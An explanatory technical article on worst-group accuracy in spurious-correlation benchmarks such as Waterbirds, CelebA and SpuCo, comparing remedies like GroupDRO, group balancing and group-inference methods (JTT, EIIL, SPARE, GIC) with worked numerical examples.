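# Spurious-correlation benchmarks with many groups and classes: group inference and hyperparameter selection

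## Groups, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and training adjusts their parameters, usually millions of numbers, until their outputs match the labels on a collection of example pictures. A network can learn any pattern that helps predict those labels, including accidents of how the pictures were gathered. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks for recognizing pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Such a network can score well on average and still fail on examples where the accidental pattern doesn't hold.

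### The Waterbirds task

The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 5% in front of a forest. For landbirds the proportions are reversed. A network can therefore get 95% of the training labels right using only the background.

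The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps both the bird names and the background names, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water, 1,057 landbirds on land, 184 waterbirds on land and 56 landbirds on water. The 95:5 rule fits both versions, but Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the smallest set consists of waterbirds on land. Their labelling rule also supports the first version, because only a minority of the 200 species in the source photographs are seabirds or waterfowl, so landbirds should be the larger class. The error probably did not affect the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, since their methods depend on the sizes of the sets and not on their names.

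The *class* is the answer the classifier should give, which in Waterbirds is waterbird or landbird. A *core feature*, such as the bird's shape, defines the class and predicts it everywhere. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, accompanies a class in most training examples but does not define it. A *group* is all the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. Within a class, the *majority group* has the spurious feature usual for that class, and any other group is a *minority group*. The minority groups in Waterbirds are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, 240 images in all.

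The other common task uses CelebA, whose training set has 162,770 portraits of celebrities. The classifier has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. Unlike in Waterbirds, only one class is strongly imbalanced. Idrissi and colleagues count 22,880 women and only 1,387 men in the blond class, but 71,629 women and 66,874 men in the dark-haired class, so the terms "majority" and "minority" mean very little for dark-haired people. Sex is still a useful shortcut because 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with only 2.0% of the men, and the classifier does worst on blond men.

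### Training, validation and test data

Researchers divide a dataset into training, validation and test sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose the *hyperparameters*, which are settings that must be fixed before training starts or that determine when it stops. Examples are the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), weight decay (a penalty on large parameters, also called an ℓ2 penalty) and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). A *configuration* is one complete choice of these settings. Researchers train a network under each of several configurations, keep the network that scores best on the validation set, and measure its performance on the test set, which they have not used for training or selection.

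Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set of Waterbirds. They balanced the validation and test sets, with half of each class on land and half on water, because accuracy measured on small groups is unreliable. If the 5,794 test images had the same proportions as the training set, about 68 of them would show waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would shift that group's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The Hugging Face dataset card also gives the 50:50 split. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) has a table that gives 95:5 for the Waterbirds test set as well, which does not match the original construction.

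### Average and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its class, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the output of the network, and the loss $\ell$ a number that grows as the output departs from the correct class. Sorting the sum by group shows where the trouble starts. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and mean loss $L_g(\theta)$, the quantity that ERM minimizes equals

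$$\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or 1.2%, in this sum. Ye and colleagues explain that a network trained this way will favour the spurious feature when that feature is also the easier one to learn.

Three scores describe the result. Let $A_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$ that the network classifies correctly. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g A_g,\qquad \text{average accuracy}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}A_g$$

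$$\text{accuracy disparity}=\text{average accuracy}-\text{worst-group accuracy}$$

Joshi and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their formula gives negative numbers for the same gap. The average weights each group's test accuracy by $n_g/n$, the group's share of the training set. This weighting undoes the rebalancing of the Waterbirds test set and estimates the network's accuracy on new data with the training set's group proportions.

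An invented classifier shows what the weights do. Suppose it has learned something about birds but leans heavily on the background:

| Group | Training images | Weight | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 75% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 50% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |

The classifier's worst-group accuracy is 50%, which is chance level for two classes. Its average accuracy is 96.6%, so the disparity is 46.6 points. On the two majority groups alone it would score 98.1%, only 1.5 points above the average. These two figures must be close because the majority groups hold 95% of the weight in the average. If the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 50% to 0%, its average accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points. A program that used only the background would score 95.0%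 on average and 0% on its worst group.

Real networks behave similarly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, with ERM until it fitted every Waterbirds training image, and measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. They then trained two more networks on Waterbirds, still with ERM but with different settings. A much stronger ℓ2 penalty gave 95.7% average and 21.3% worst-group accuracy, and training for a single epoch gave 93.8% and 6.7%. Across the three Waterbirds networks, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 50 points while average accuracy varied by only 3.5.

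### Two remedies for known groups

If every training example has a group label, one can change how much each group counts. The simplest way is *group balancing*, which samples training batches so that every group appears equally often. On Waterbirds, each group then supplies a quarter of the examples. Over 4,795 draws, each picture of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while the number of landbirds on land drawn is about a third of that group's size. The background then no longer predicts the class. Idrissi and colleagues also tried a cruder version that discards images until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, and worst-group accuracy still reached 89.1%.

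Group balancing fixes the weights in advance, although some groups are harder to fit than others at equal weight. Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

This min-max problem asks for the parameters whose worst group has the lowest loss. Jumping to whichever group is currently worst makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$, with all weights positive and summing to one, and move these weights gradually. One training step runs as follows. The algorithm picks a group at random, each with the same probability, and draws an example $(x,y)$ from it. It then raises the weight of that group according to the loss on the example,

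$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big),$$

and rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. Finally it updates the network in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$. The constant $\eta_q$ sets how quickly the weights react.

For example, four groups might start with weights of 25% each and have losses of 0.1, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.2. With $\eta_q$ set to 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues use, the weights after one draw from each group are 23.6%, 25.3%, 27.2% and 23.9%. If the losses stayed the same for ten such rounds, the group with loss 1.5 would hold 49.6% of the weight and the group with loss 0.1 would hold 12.2%. In practice, the extra weight lowers the high loss, and the weights shift again.

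GroupDRO has a weakness with networks large enough to fit every training image. Every group's loss falls close to zero, so the maximum does too, and the objective has nothing left to correct. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found the same worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO and ERM under standard settings, 41.1%. They also report no improvement on Waterbirds, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 76.9% for GroupDRO and 60.0% for ERM. Preventing the network from fitting the training set perfectly helped on both datasets. A strong ℓ2 penalty raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, and stopping after one epoch raised it to 86.0% and 88.3%.

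A further correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss inside the maximum, where $C$ is a hyperparameter, because a network generalizes worse from few examples than from many. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land receive an extra 0.27 and landbirds on land 0.03, so the small group has to reach a lower training loss before it stops being the worst. With this correction, worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about three points.

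Whether the moving weights are worth the trouble is less clear than one might expect. These are the worst-group accuracies from three studies that tuned both methods:

| Study | Waterbirds, group balancing | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, group balancing | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 88.0 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
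| Joshi and colleagues | 88.1 | 85.7 | 88.6 | 89.4 |

Joshi and colleagues write that group balancing can beat GroupDRO on all their datasets, but in their CelebA results GroupDRO scores 0.8 points higher, a difference within the error bars. On Waterbirds, the only clear win for GroupDRO comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who took the objective from earlier work and designed the gradual weight updates. Their comparison applied the $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ correction to GroupDRO but not to group balancing. On this evidence, the two methods look roughly equal, with a modest edge for GroupDRO on CelebA.

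The gap between GroupDRO and group balancing is larger on MultiNLI, a language task. The classifier decides whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature, because they often accompany contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues measured 77.7% worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO and 64.8% for group balancing, slightly below the 66.4% of ERM. Idrissi and colleagues also found a gap of more than eight points between the two methods. They suspect that balancing is too drastic for this dataset because only a small share of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut is mild and the network loses more than it gains when balancing removes it.

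### Three levels of access to group labels

Both remedies require the group label of every training example. In Waterbirds, these labels are known from how the dataset was constructed. For real-world photographs, a person usually has to identify the spurious feature and then record it for each picture. How much of this labelling a method requires is therefore as important as its score, and there are three levels.

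With group labels on both the training and the validation set, group balancing and GroupDRO apply directly. On CelebA this means 182,637 labelled portraits.

With group labels on the validation set only, the number falls to 19,867. Some methods also use these labels for training, for instance to train a second network that predicts the groups of the training examples. Others infer the training groups from the behaviour of a network trained with ERM, and Joshi and colleagues class these separately as group inference methods. The name can mislead, because in their experiments these methods still need labelled validation data to select hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method they compare, including plain ERM, depends on validation labels for this purpose.

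Without any group labels, researchers cannot compute worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so they have to pick the configuration by some other score. The obvious candidate is average accuracy, which on Waterbirds would be 95% for the program that uses only backgrounds.

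## How group labels are inferred from a trained model

A network trained with ERM classifies some groups much more accurately than others, so its response to a training image is a clue to the image's group. Group inference methods first train a network, called the *reference model*, with ERM on images and class labels alone. They use its errors, outputs or internal features to guess the groups, and most then train a second network with upsampling, group balancing or GroupDRO on the guessed groups.

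Two numbers measure the quality of the inferred group labels. *Precision* is the share of the images marked as minority that belong to a minority group. *Recall* is the share of all minority images that the method marks as minority.

### JTT and Learning from Failure

The simplest clue to an image's group is whether the reference model misclassifies it. In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train the reference model for $T$ epochs and collect every training image it misclassifies in an *error set*. They then train a second network on a dataset that contains each image of the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other image once. JTT adds two hyperparameters to those of ERM, $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, and Liu and colleagues tune both on a validation set with group labels.

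JTT assumes that at epoch $T$ the reference model has learned the spurious feature but has not yet memorized the minority images. If training runs too long, the model fits every training image and the error set is empty. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found high worst-group accuracy only between 40 and 60.

In an invented example, a class has 950 majority and 50 minority images, and the reference model misclassifies 60 of the majority and 40 of the minority images. The error set holds these 100 images and has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80% for minority images. Upsampling it by a factor of $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 20$ gives an epoch of 2,000 images from the error set and 900 others. Minority images make up 20 × 40 + 10 = 810 of these 2,900, so their share rises from 5% to about 28%.

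Low precision limits the minority share of the upsampled data. Even with a very large $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, that share cannot exceed 40%, because the other 60% of the error set comes from the majority group. Low recall leaves minority images out of the error set, and upsampling then shrinks their share of the data. The ten minority images missed here fall from 1% of the original data to 0.3% of the upsampled data.

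On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues measured the error set's precision as 19.1% and its recall as 87.5%, counting only the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Their breakdown by group shows that the error set has about 260 images, of which about 50 show waterbirds on land and 70 show landbirds on water. For the two minority groups together, precision is therefore roughly 46% and recall roughly 50%. Nearly all the remaining images show waterbirds on water, a majority group.

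When Liu and colleagues removed these misplaced images of waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suspect that the images were there because of class imbalance, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Upsampling any waterbird would then help to correct that imbalance. In another test, they replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that on Waterbirds the mix of groups in the error set matters much more than which images represent them.

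Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set while the second network trained. Updating it every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1% respectively, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly higher than with a fixed error set. Frequent updates probably lower accuracy because minority images leave the set as soon as the second network classifies them correctly, and the network then gradually starts relying on the background again.

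Across two image and two language tasks, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO, which uses true group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for JTT and 91.4% for GroupDRO.

Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues published in 2020, revises its guess throughout training. As Liu and colleagues describe it, two networks train side by side. One of them is deliberately biased by its loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class and $q$ is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of the usual one, so images that the network already classifies well count for more, and its preference for easy patterns grows. The other network gives each image the weight

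$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the ordinary loss of the biased network on the image and $\ell_D$ that of the other network. Suppose the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird and the other network gives it 50%. The image then gets a weight of 0.77. With probabilities of 95% and 70%, a waterbird on water gets 0.13. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Learning from Failure reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, which is 8.7 and 3.9 points below JTT.

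### EIIL

Creager and colleagues proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) in 2021. It borrows from *invariant learning*, a family of methods for data from several known environments, such as different hospitals. A predictor that uses only core features should work equally well in every environment without adjustment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) checks this by multiplying the network's output by a number $w$. If some $w$ other than 1 lowers the loss in any environment, the predictor is not invariant. The IRM penalty is the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to $w$, taken at $w=1$ and summed over the environments (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022, *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*).

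Invariant learning keeps the environments fixed and changes the network to make this penalty small. EIIL keeps the reference model $f$ fixed and looks for the environments that make the penalty as large as possible. Each training image $i$ gets a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the degree to which it belongs to environment 1, and the remainder $1-q_i$ belongs to environment 2. The search for this soft split maximizes

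$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac1n\sum_i q_i\,\ell\big(wf(x_i),y_i\big)\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac1n\sum_i (1-q_i)\,\ell\big(wf(x_i),y_i\big)\right)^2\quad\text{at } w=1.$$

One can work out where the maximum lies for two classes and the usual logistic loss. Let $d_i$ be the derivative of the loss on image $i$ with respect to $w$. If the reference model classifies the image correctly, a more confident output would lower the loss, so $d_i$ is negative. If it misclassifies the image, $d_i$ is positive. Because the sum of $d_i$ over both environments is the same however one divides the images, the two squares are largest when the environments' sums differ as much as possible. This happens when one environment contains all the negative values and the other all the positive ones, so the ideal split separates the reference model's correct answers from its errors.

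Given the same reference model, EIIL and JTT target the same images in a two-class task. EIIL then passes its environments to GroupDRO, while JTT upsamples those images. With more than two classes, EIIL's ideal split isolates only the errors in which the output for the correct class is below the average of all outputs weighted by their predicted probabilities.

EIIL users have to choose when to stop training the reference model, how long to run the search, and the GroupDRO settings. EIIL also needs a reference model that relies mainly on the spurious feature. If the model relied on the core feature instead, its errors would be on hard or mislabelled images and would not help identify the groups.

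### GEORGE and SPARE

Clustering can use differences among the images that the reference model classifies correctly, which an error set does not record, and can find more than one minority group in a class. GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) trains the reference model to the end, clusters the images of each class by the model's internal features, and runs GroupDRO on the clusters. Its weakness is that it clusters after training, when the network has usually fitted the minority images as well. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports 76.2% worst-group accuracy for GEORGE on Waterbirds and 54.9% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM.

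Their own method, SPARE, trains the reference model for one or two epochs and then sorts the images of each class into $k$ clusters by the network's output. It chooses $k$ separately for each class using silhouette analysis, which scores a clustering by how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Silhouette analysis needs at least two clusters, so SPARE also divides classes that have no spurious feature. The second network then trains on batches in which each image appears with a probability proportional to $(1/\text{cluster size})^{\lambda}$, where the silhouette score determines $\lambda$.

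If SPARE divided the invented class above into the same clusters of 100 and 900 images, $\lambda=1$ would give each cluster half of the draws, and the minority would make up 21% of the draws. With $\lambda=2$, the minority would make up 36%.

Yang and colleagues justify the early timing with a theorem about a simplified case. A network with two layers learns to tell two classes apart from inputs that are each the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and random noise, with all features perpendicular to one another. They prove that the network behaves almost like a linear function at first. After $t$ steps, the two features of a majority image in class $c$ contribute to the output in proportion to

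$$\text{core: } t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad \text{spurious: } t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those images with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of images in the other class with that feature.

If two classes like the invented one each have 950 majority and 50 minority images, and the core and spurious features are equally strong, the factors are 1,000/2,000 = 0.50 for the core feature and (950 − 50)/2,000 = 0.45 for the spurious one. For a majority image, the contributions add up to 0.95. For a minority image, the spurious feature points to the other class, which leaves 0.05. Both outputs are on the correct side of zero, so without noise an error set would be empty. But a clustering algorithm can still separate the groups because their outputs are far apart. The network starts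 to misclassify minority images only when $\|v_s\|^2$ exceeds $\|v_c\|^2$ by more than 11%.

A second theorem shows that, when the near-linear phase ends, the core feature's contribution for majority images is at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features and the target output is 1 or −1. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14. Both theorems require the spurious feature to be strong or clean compared with the core feature. In practice, SPARE works less well when the network learns the spurious feature late.

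Yang and colleagues present SPARE as a method that can do without group labels on the validation set. On the standard benchmarks they did use such labels, to choose the epoch at which the clusters had the highest recall. They tested it without labels on Restricted ImageNet, a photograph collection with nine broad classes. They inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 by eye and discovered that the network associated green leaves with insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured minority recall for four methods:

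| Method | Minority recall |
|---|---|
| SPARE | 92.8% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% |
| JTT | 82.6% |
| EIIL | 78.8% |

This ranking somewhat favours SPARE, because SPARE helped find the groups used as the standard. The comparison also leaves out precision, and a method can raise its recall by marking more images.

On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report 91.6% worst-group accuracy for SPARE, compared with 89.9% for GroupDRO with true group labels. When they ran GroupDRO on SPARE's clusters, it reached 87.6%, compared with 83.5% for EIIL, which also uses GroupDRO. About four points of SPARE's lead over EIIL therefore come from its groups, and the other four from its sampling rule. JTT's upsampling reached 86.2% on SPARE's clusters. Yang and colleagues write that this is 4.5 points above JTT itself, but the scores they list differ by only 3.1 points, which is within the error bars.

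### GIC and NSF

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, argue that researchers have worked on the second training run and neglected how accurately the groups are inferred. Their method, group inference via data comparison (GIC), uses a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds. In the validation set, half of each class appears on water, so that figure falls to the overall share of waterbirds, which is about 23% if the classes have the same proportions as in training. The relation between a bird's shape and its class stays the same. A feature whose relation to the class changes between the datasets is therefore probably spurious.

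GIC first turns every picture into a list of features with an image network. It then trains a single-layer classifier on these features to output a guess $\hat y_s$ at the value of the spurious feature. Training minimizes

$$H(y,\hat y_s)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small if $\hat y_s$ predicts the class $y$ well in the training set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is large if the relation between $\hat y_s$ and the class differs between the training and comparison data. The hyperparameter $\gamma$ balances the two. The class and $\hat y_s$ together define the group. If the comparison data have no class labels, GIC compares the distributions of the image features instead.

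Han and Zou fed groups from several sources into four training methods. Among them were GroupDRO and mixup, which blends pairs of images so that the spurious feature no longer goes with the class. With these two methods, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, GroupDRO | Waterbirds, mixup | CelebA, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.6 | 77.2 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
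| EIIL's split | 77.2 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| GIC | 80.2 | 82.1 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| True group labels | 89.9 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

GroupDRO scores 9.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 5.1 points lower on CelebA with labels inferred by GIC than with true labels. With mixup, the gap is only 2.9 points on Waterbirds, and there is no gap on CelebA. Results also depend considerably on the laboratory. For EIIL on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report 83.5%, but Han and Zou report only 77.2%.

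Han and Zou attribute the good result with mixup to the kind of mistake GIC makes. Of the CelebA portraits in which GIC guessed the person's sex wrongly, 91.7% showed women with short hair. The guessed group of blond men therefore contains many women, which hurts methods that upsample it. The same mistake may help mixup, because blending a long-haired blond woman with a short-haired one weakens the link between long hair and blondness.

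It is less clear that the comparison between datasets explains GIC's lead on CelebA. Han and Zou note that GIC reduces to ordinary inference from ERM when the two datasets have the same group proportions. By their counts, 24.2% of women are blond in CelebA's training set and 25.2% in its validation set, compared with 2.0% and 2.2% of men. Another part of the method may be responsible. On CelebA, for example, GIC uses features from a network that had never trained on those portraits.

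*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages the internal features of all images in a class to get the class's centre, then finds the nearest centre for each image. Images nearest to their own class's centre count as majority and the others as minority. The minority set is thus again an error set, here the images that a nearest-centre classifier gets wrong.

Li and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with two classes, the rule separates the groups perfectly when $B^2(2\rho-1)>1$. Here $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature, the core feature has strength 1, and $\rho$ is the share of each class that belongs to the majority. $B^2$ must exceed 2 when the majority share is 75%, and 1.11 when it is 95%, which is the same threshold at which minority images become errors in the example for SPARE. If the spurious feature is weaker, the rule finds no minority, and the method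 leaves the class out of its correction.

The method, called NSF for "neutralizing spurious features", averages the mean features of the majority and minority sets with equal weight. It then learns a scaling and shift for each feature that moves the images of a class towards this neutral average, and retrains only the final classifier. Li and colleagues report a gain of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

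The methods also differ in how many groups they can return:

| Method | Clue | Output | Main settings for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Errors after $T$ epochs | One error set | $T$ |
| Learning from Failure | Losses throughout training | A weight for each image, no groups | $q$ |
| EIIL | Losses at a chosen epoch | Two environments | Epoch, length of search |
| GEORGE | Features after training | $k$ clusters per class | $k$ |
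| SPARE | Outputs after the first epochs | $k$ clusters per class | Epoch ($k$ chosen automatically) |
| GIC | Features and a second dataset | Two groups per class in the published tests | $\gamma$, number of epochs |
| NSF | Distances between features | Two sets per class | None beyond the reference model's |

If a class has one majority and three minority groups, JTT puts the images it finds from all three minority groups into the same error set. Upsampling then multiplies these images by the same factor, so the smallest of the three groups remains the smallest. GEORGE and SPARE could in principle separate the three groups.

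### What training data alone cannot settle

No method can identify the spurious feature from the training images and class labels alone, unless it makes a further assumption. Suppose that every image shows a shape and a colour. The shape agrees with the class label in 75% of the training images and the colour in 80%, and the two are independent among images with the same label. Shape could be the core feature, with 25% of the labels wrong and an accidental link between colour and label. Colour could equally be the core feature, with 20% of the labels wrong and an accidental link between shape and label. Both cases produce the same training data, so any procedure that uses only these data will return the same groups in both, and the groups will be wrong in at least one.

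JTT and EIIL would mark the images whose colour disagrees with the label, because a reference model would rely mostly on colour, the stronger predictor. If colour is the core feature, these are the mislabelled images, and upsampling them would make the second network worse. Li and colleagues similarly point out that, on coloured digits, a method that assumes simple features such as colour are spurious works when the task is to name the digit but fails when it is to name the colour.

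Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some prior knowledge about the spurious correlation is necessary. In JTT, EIIL and SPARE, this knowledge is the assumption that whatever the network relies on first or most strongly is spurious. ZIN (Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses auxiliary information, which according to Han and Zou can be recording times or additional image annotations. GIC uses its second dataset. In the example of shapes and colours, a second dataset would show that colour is the spurious feature if colour agreed with the label in only 50% of its images while shape still agreed in 75%. Han and Zou also suggest making comparison data by resampling the training set according to the reference model's errors. This adds no outside information, so it relies on the same assumption as JTT.

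Group inference can fail even when the reference model uses only spurious features. Chen and colleagues prove this for two spurious features of different strength. Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images and a small patch in the corner agrees in 80%, independently of each other for a given label. The reference model follows the colour when the two disagree, so it misclassifies exactly the images whose colour disagrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label in 80% of both the misclassified and the correctly classified images, which form the two inferred groups. Because this rate is the same in both groups, as it would be for a core feature, invariant learning has no basis for discarding the patch. Group balancing also fails, because sampling the two groups equally removes the correlation between colour and label but leaves the patch agreeing with the label in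 80% of the images.

Chen and colleagues derive two general conditions that inferred groups must meet. The first, *falsity exposure*, requires that anything computed from the spurious features either be useless for predicting the label or relate to the label differently in different groups. The patch violates this condition. The second, *label balance*, requires every group to have the same class proportions. EIIL's groups can violate this too. On MultiNLI, the ratio between two of the classes was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other.

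Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, SCILL, that replaces the two-way split with finer layers. It sorts the images by the reference model's output and keeps dividing them until a statistical test detects no relation between output and label within each layer. It then weights the images so that every layer has the same class proportions. They prove that the best network under this scheme ignores the spurious features if the core and spurious features are independent within each class and the reference model is the best possible predictor that uses only spurious features.

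The experiment used handwritten digits with a colour and a patch as spurious features and 25% wrong labels, which limited the achievable accuracy to about 75%. Models were trained with IRM and selected on data from the test distribution. Accuracy was 63.6% with EIIL's groups and 63.9% with the true majority and minority groups. Identifying these groups with perfect precision and recall therefore added only 0.3 percentage points, because a division into two groups cannot expose both spurious features. Using layers from an ideal reference model raised accuracy to 70.2%. SCILL reached 67.5% with a reference model trained by ERM, which can also pick up core features.

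## The benchmarks, their datasets and their test procedure

Most of the results so far come from Waterbirds and CelebA, which each have two classes, four groups and one spurious feature that networks learn early in training. In the Waterbirds test in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the remedies' worst-group accuracy ranged from 83.1% to 92.7%, excluding a baseline that balances only the classes. Joshi, Yang and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they argued that such datasets are too simple because nearly all remedies reach a similar worst-group accuracy on them.

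Their other, stronger objection concerns pretraining. Researchers normally start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Joshi and colleagues started from random parameters instead, no method did much better than chance on Waterbirds. Even group balancing with the true labels reached only 50.6%. A high score with a pretrained network may therefore mean only that the method makes better use of features the network already had.

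The 2023 paper came with a software package, SpuCo, and two new datasets, SpuCoMNIST and SpuCoAnimals. Version 5 of the same preprint is *Challenges and Opportunities*, the source of Joshi and colleagues' scores above, and most of its content is new. Joshi and colleagues dropped SpuCoMNIST, added a new dataset, SpuCoSun, and an existing one, UrbanCars, and report training more than 5,000 models. Version 5 cites a preprint from April 2024, so it dates from that month or later.

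SpuCoMNIST shows handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the 2023 experiments, pairs of consecutive digits formed five classes, and 99.5% of each class's training images had that class's usual colour. Five classes and five colours give 25 groups. Experimenters can make the colour harder to learn by shrinking the coloured patch, or by choosing the same number of coloured pixels from a wider range. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch and 97.0% with a small one. According to SpuCo's documentation, users can also add wrong labels and corrupt the digits.

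### UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals

UrbanCars comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which studies whether suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely more on another. The two classes are urban cars and country cars. Every picture has two spurious features, the background and an object that appears with the car, and each can be urban or country. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.

Within each class of UrbanCars, the four groups make up 90.25%, 4.75%, 4.75% and 0.25% of the training images. These shares result if each spurious feature agrees with the class in 95% of the images, independently of the other (0.95², 0.95 × 0.05 twice, and 0.05²). The training set has 7,989 images, so the rarest group in each class has only about ten. The 2023 version of SpuCo dismissed UrbanCars and the computer-generated Spawrious as containing only one spurious feature. This was wrong about UrbanCars, which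 version 5 describes correctly.

SpuCoAnimals consists of photographs from ImageNet. Joshi and colleagues merged ImageNet's fine-grained categories into four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, while small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. The birds have only land or water labels and the dogs only indoor or outdoor labels, so there are eight groups.

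Joshi and colleagues labelled these backgrounds automatically with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which can score how well a caption fits a picture. They gave it captions such as "grass background" and "lake background" for the birds and "couch background" and "road background" for the dogs, and sorted each picture by its best-matching caption. The "true" groups of SpuCoAnimals therefore come from a network's output and will contain some errors.

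The backgrounds also overlap between classes. According to the counts in version 5, CLIP matched 74% of the landbirds on land and 92% of the big dogs outdoors to grass. A network often can't tell these two classes apart from the background alone, so it has to learn at least the difference between a bird and a dog.

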